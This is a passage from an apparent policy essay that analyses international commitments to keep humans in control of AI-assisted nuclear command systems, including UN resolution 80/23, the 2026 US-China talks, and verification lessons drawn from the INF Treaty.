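On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The line, quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), comes from accounts of the meeting, not from a treaty. Biden and Xi did not define human control or set up a way to verify that the other side was maintaining it. The line covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warnings and plans on which a leader would base it. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, call it "a valuable first step" in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), though they think progress among the nuclear states has been modest.

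Stated American policy is broader. The promise in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which General Cotton later repeated to the Senate, covers informing a president's nuclear decision as well as executing it. France and Britain use almost the same words. But each new administration can rewrite the posture review. Congress put a similar principle into the defence authorisation act for 2025, stating as policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. A statement of policy does not by itself ban any system or withhold any money. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress had passed neither by late November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

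These commitments allow wide use of AI in the work that comes before a decision. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for its command network, then called JADC2, made connecting NC3 to that network one of five priorities. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments now have to turn a broad political principle into operational safeguards.

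### The vote on resolution 80/23

In 2025 Mexico proposed that the UN General Assembly take up the subject, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the full Assembly's vote as 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. None of the nuclear-armed states voted for it.

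| State | Vote in December 2025 | Promise of human control cited in the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Yes, with China |
| France | Against | Yes, with Britain |
| Britain | Against | Yes, with France |
| Russia | Against | No |
| Israel | Against | No |
| North Korea | Against | No |
| China | Abstained | Yes, with the United States |
| India | Abstained | No |
| Pakistan | Abstained | No |

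The UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming this and to rule out systems that would start a decision on nuclear use on their own. A General Assembly resolution of this kind is only a recommendation, even though this one uses the word "demands".

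The Assembly came closer to addressing speed than Biden and Xi had. In the preamble, it expressed concern that AI could bring "shortened action and response windows" and so raise the risk of accidental or unintended use, but nothing it asked governments to do would lengthen those windows.

The votes are poor evidence that nuclear states want machines to launch missiles, since three of the six opponents had already promised human control. The opponents may have objected to details of the text. The demand covers whole NC3 systems, parts of which have been automatic for decades, such as the transmission of an American launch order. Publishing a detailed doctrine might show an enemy what to attack. The Assembly also described human control as a measure "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which a country that plans to keep its arsenal may not want to endorse.

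The United States and Russia may also object to UN action on military AI in general. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that both opposed a broader resolution on the subject. Only five countries voted against it in committee, so at least three of the eight that opposed the nuclear resolution must have objected to something specific to that resolution.

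### The talks of 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. They seem to have had no common promise on AI in December 2025, since the General Assembly cited separate promises by the United States and China and by France and Britain. The Arms Control Association reported in November 2026 that nuclear-weapon states had been consulting one another. A promise by all five would matter mainly because it would include Russia.

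Donald Trump and Xi made more visible progress in September 2026, when they met at the White House and agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that each side would use the channel to alert the other to serious incidents, and that he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

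Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This covers more than nuclear weapons, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. In the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

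Bessent's description is also somewhat inconsistent, because its first half covers every military decision and its second half covers only major actions. If the limit applies only to major actions, an uncrewed ship could fire on another vessel without human approval, which is roughly how the crisis began in the Hoover Institution's game.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the first three-way meeting of the leaders of the largest nuclear powers. Their joint statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. It also set no deadline or format for the dialogue, as Gulf News points out in *'No winners in nuclear war'*. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals,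 had expired in February.

### What a human decision leaves unchanged

Several dangerous arrangements are compatible with human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system arguably kept a human in control, because it left the launch to an officer. Launch on warning does too, even if a president has only two minutes to decide. An order that lets a junior officer launch once he loses contact with his superiors would also qualify, because Biden and Xi did not specify which human must make the decision.

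The Shenzhen agreement would not have prevented the attack on Iran in February 2026. Trump approved the strikes himself, and people approved the targets, including the school at Minab.

AI can push toward early action by exposing hidden forces, shortening the time to decide and making each side afraid of being slower. A rule that humans must decide won't hide a launcher from a satellite or slow down a conventional missile heading for it, so F and S in the earlier model don't change. Nor will the rule give more time to a leader who has only two minutes to decide.

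The rule somewhat eases the fear of being slower than a rival. A government that believes its rival has kept machines out of the launch decision has one less reason to automate its own. But it has to take this on trust, and its generals may worry more about losing a conventional war to faster software, which the 2024 statement does not cover.

Human control matters most when there is almost no time left to decide. In the earlier example of a hypersonic weapon, an AI check left one minute for the decision, probably too little to find and brief a president. A government could then launch before impact only by giving authority in advance to a machine or to an officer on duty. The promises made so far rule out only the first option. A government that refused both would have to build forces and a command system that could survive the attack, as Blair recommended.

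### The INF Treaty and missiles that could be counted

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, removed weapons that left leaders very little time to respond to an attack, though it contained no rule about who could order a launch. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Pershing II.

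Moscow expected eight minutes' warning of a Pershing II strike. By the American times in the earlier table, checking an alarm and launching take thirteen minutes, so a leader would have had no time to decide. An ICBM seen by satellite leaves a leader twelve minutes to decide.

The treaty had large gaps. It did not cover missiles on submarines, which could still arrive quickly, and China was never a party. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Dark Eagle's reported range falls within the range the treaty banned, although its makers could have argued that the treaty did not apply because a glider is neither a ballistic nor a cruise missile.

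The INF Treaty was enforceable for as long as it was partly because missiles are large and stay in known places. Inspectors could visit a base, count the missiles and watch crews destroy them. Fujimoto and Benz describe a harder case, in which the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors told the missiles apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Both governments could accept the reading because it was a physical measurement that any trained expert could repeat.

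Nobody has an equivalent detector for software. A program that ranks targets may be a slightly altered copy of one that ranks spare parts, and its owner can restore a banned version minutes after inspectors leave. Reading a large model's code doesn't reveal how it will behave. Testing it helps only if the test resembles a real crisis, as GPT-5.2's games with and without deadlines showed. Researchers are trying to explain what happens inside such models, but Fujimoto and Benz say the methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

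An inspector who could study a country's nuclear warning software thoroughly enough to verify a promise would also learn how to deceive the software. Inspectors also can't observe how long commanders will wait to be sure that an attack is real, which is the problem Schelling saw with warning systems.

Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies now lead AI development, whereas governments built nuclear weapons, and that AI may change before diplomats finish negotiating. They think it may be too early for arms control on AI and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits. Limiting the missiles that AI would guide, or where governments place them, might also be easier than limiting the AI.

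In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the sentence about nuclear war that the three leaders repeated in Shenzhen, and two years later they signed the INF Treaty. That is a reason to take general statements seriously. But in 1987 each side also had missiles that the other badly wanted removed, and nobody has yet identified a comparable trade for military software.

### Proposals that go further

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published more ambitious proposals. According to The Straits Times, both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, and the dialogue's work helps inform official talks. Neither government has publicly endorsed their ideas.

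Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to begin an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or its strategically important infrastructure. This would fill a gap in the 2024 statement, because an attack on a warning network could start a crisis long before anyone considered a launch. But the rule would still let a general order the same attack, and it wouldn't stop an air strike on a radar that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, which was Posen's concern. A ban on attacking nuclear command systems by any means would do more for crisis stability, though armed forces would have to give up some of their plans for paralysing an enemy's networks.

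A ban on AI-initiated attacks might even make an accident look deliberate. If neither government allows its software to start such an attack, the victim of one may conclude that a person ordered it. Jiang's proposed military hotline would therefore be an important addition, because a government could use it to report that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that the cause was still under investigation.

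The victim would have to believe the message. Suppose, for illustration, that it puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 50 per cent, and that a government whose software malfunctioned would always call to say so. If a deliberate attacker would make the same call eight times in ten, the call lowers that chance only to 44 per cent. If a deliberate attacker would make it only twice in ten, the chance falls to 17 per cent, well below the 0.3 threshold in the earlier model. The caller could make the message more convincing by shutting the system down or handing over its technical records, which a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to do.

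The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on could carry such messages if they decide that it covers military systems. They would also have to decide who would answer them on each side. China handles AI in the arms control department of its foreign ministry, while the United States divides the work among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that two governments can't use the same phrase for very different amounts of autonomy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points out that the phrase has no clear meaning if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or need AI to keep up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on machine recommendations unless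 governments specify which decisions are off limits.

A strict definition could address the shortage of time, for example by requiring that the person deciding have at least five minutes to consider sensor data that has not passed through the AI. In the earlier table, a president warned by satellite of an ICBM attack would have twelve minutes and could comply. A president with only radar would have two minutes, so his country would have to give up launch on warning in that case. This restriction is the rule's main attraction, but also the reason governments would probably resist it.

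The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that every nuclear state conduct fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of nuclear and related systems meant to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A good review might have caught the kind of shared fault that caused the false alarm of November 1979. Reviewers would need new methods for AI, because they can no longer assume that a system behaves largely as designed or that engineers can test it adequately.

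This is the most practical of the proposals because a government can start a review without waiting for its rivals. Fewer false alarms would reduce the risk of war by mistake even if no other country took part. But a rival can't see the results of a secret review, and it may not find it reassuring that the other side's missiles now launch more reliably. As with the early-warning satellites, a government might become more comfortable with launch on warning once reviewers had approved the system.

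### Whether restraint would cost an advantage

Trump objects to most limits because he says the United States is ahead and should stay there. At the Shenzhen summit he vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026), and afterwards he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". He has also said that he and Xi both want moderate safety regulations. Liao partly supports Trump's objection by saying that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them act faster than their opponents. If the United States slowed down alone, it could get the worst score in the earlier payoff tables.

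Bessent insisted that the United States "must stay ahead" in AI but said that requiring a human for major military operations had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He is probably right about nuclear launches, because a president gains very little from software that can start a nuclear war without him. Scharre and Depp also say that AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, so limits there should require little sacrifice.

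That case is harder to make for conventional forces. AI seems to have helped the United States strike Iran at an unusual rate, and on 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. A rule that gave people longer to check each target would reduce that speed. The reply is that a limit on both sides need not favour the slower one, and can even favour the side with less to give up. Under the INF Treaty, for example, the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States.

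But that reply depends on verification. Reagan could accept limits on American missiles because inspectors could confirm that the Soviet missiles were gone. A president who slowed American targeting would have only China's word that it had done the same. China also has reasons to distrust the United States. It argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.
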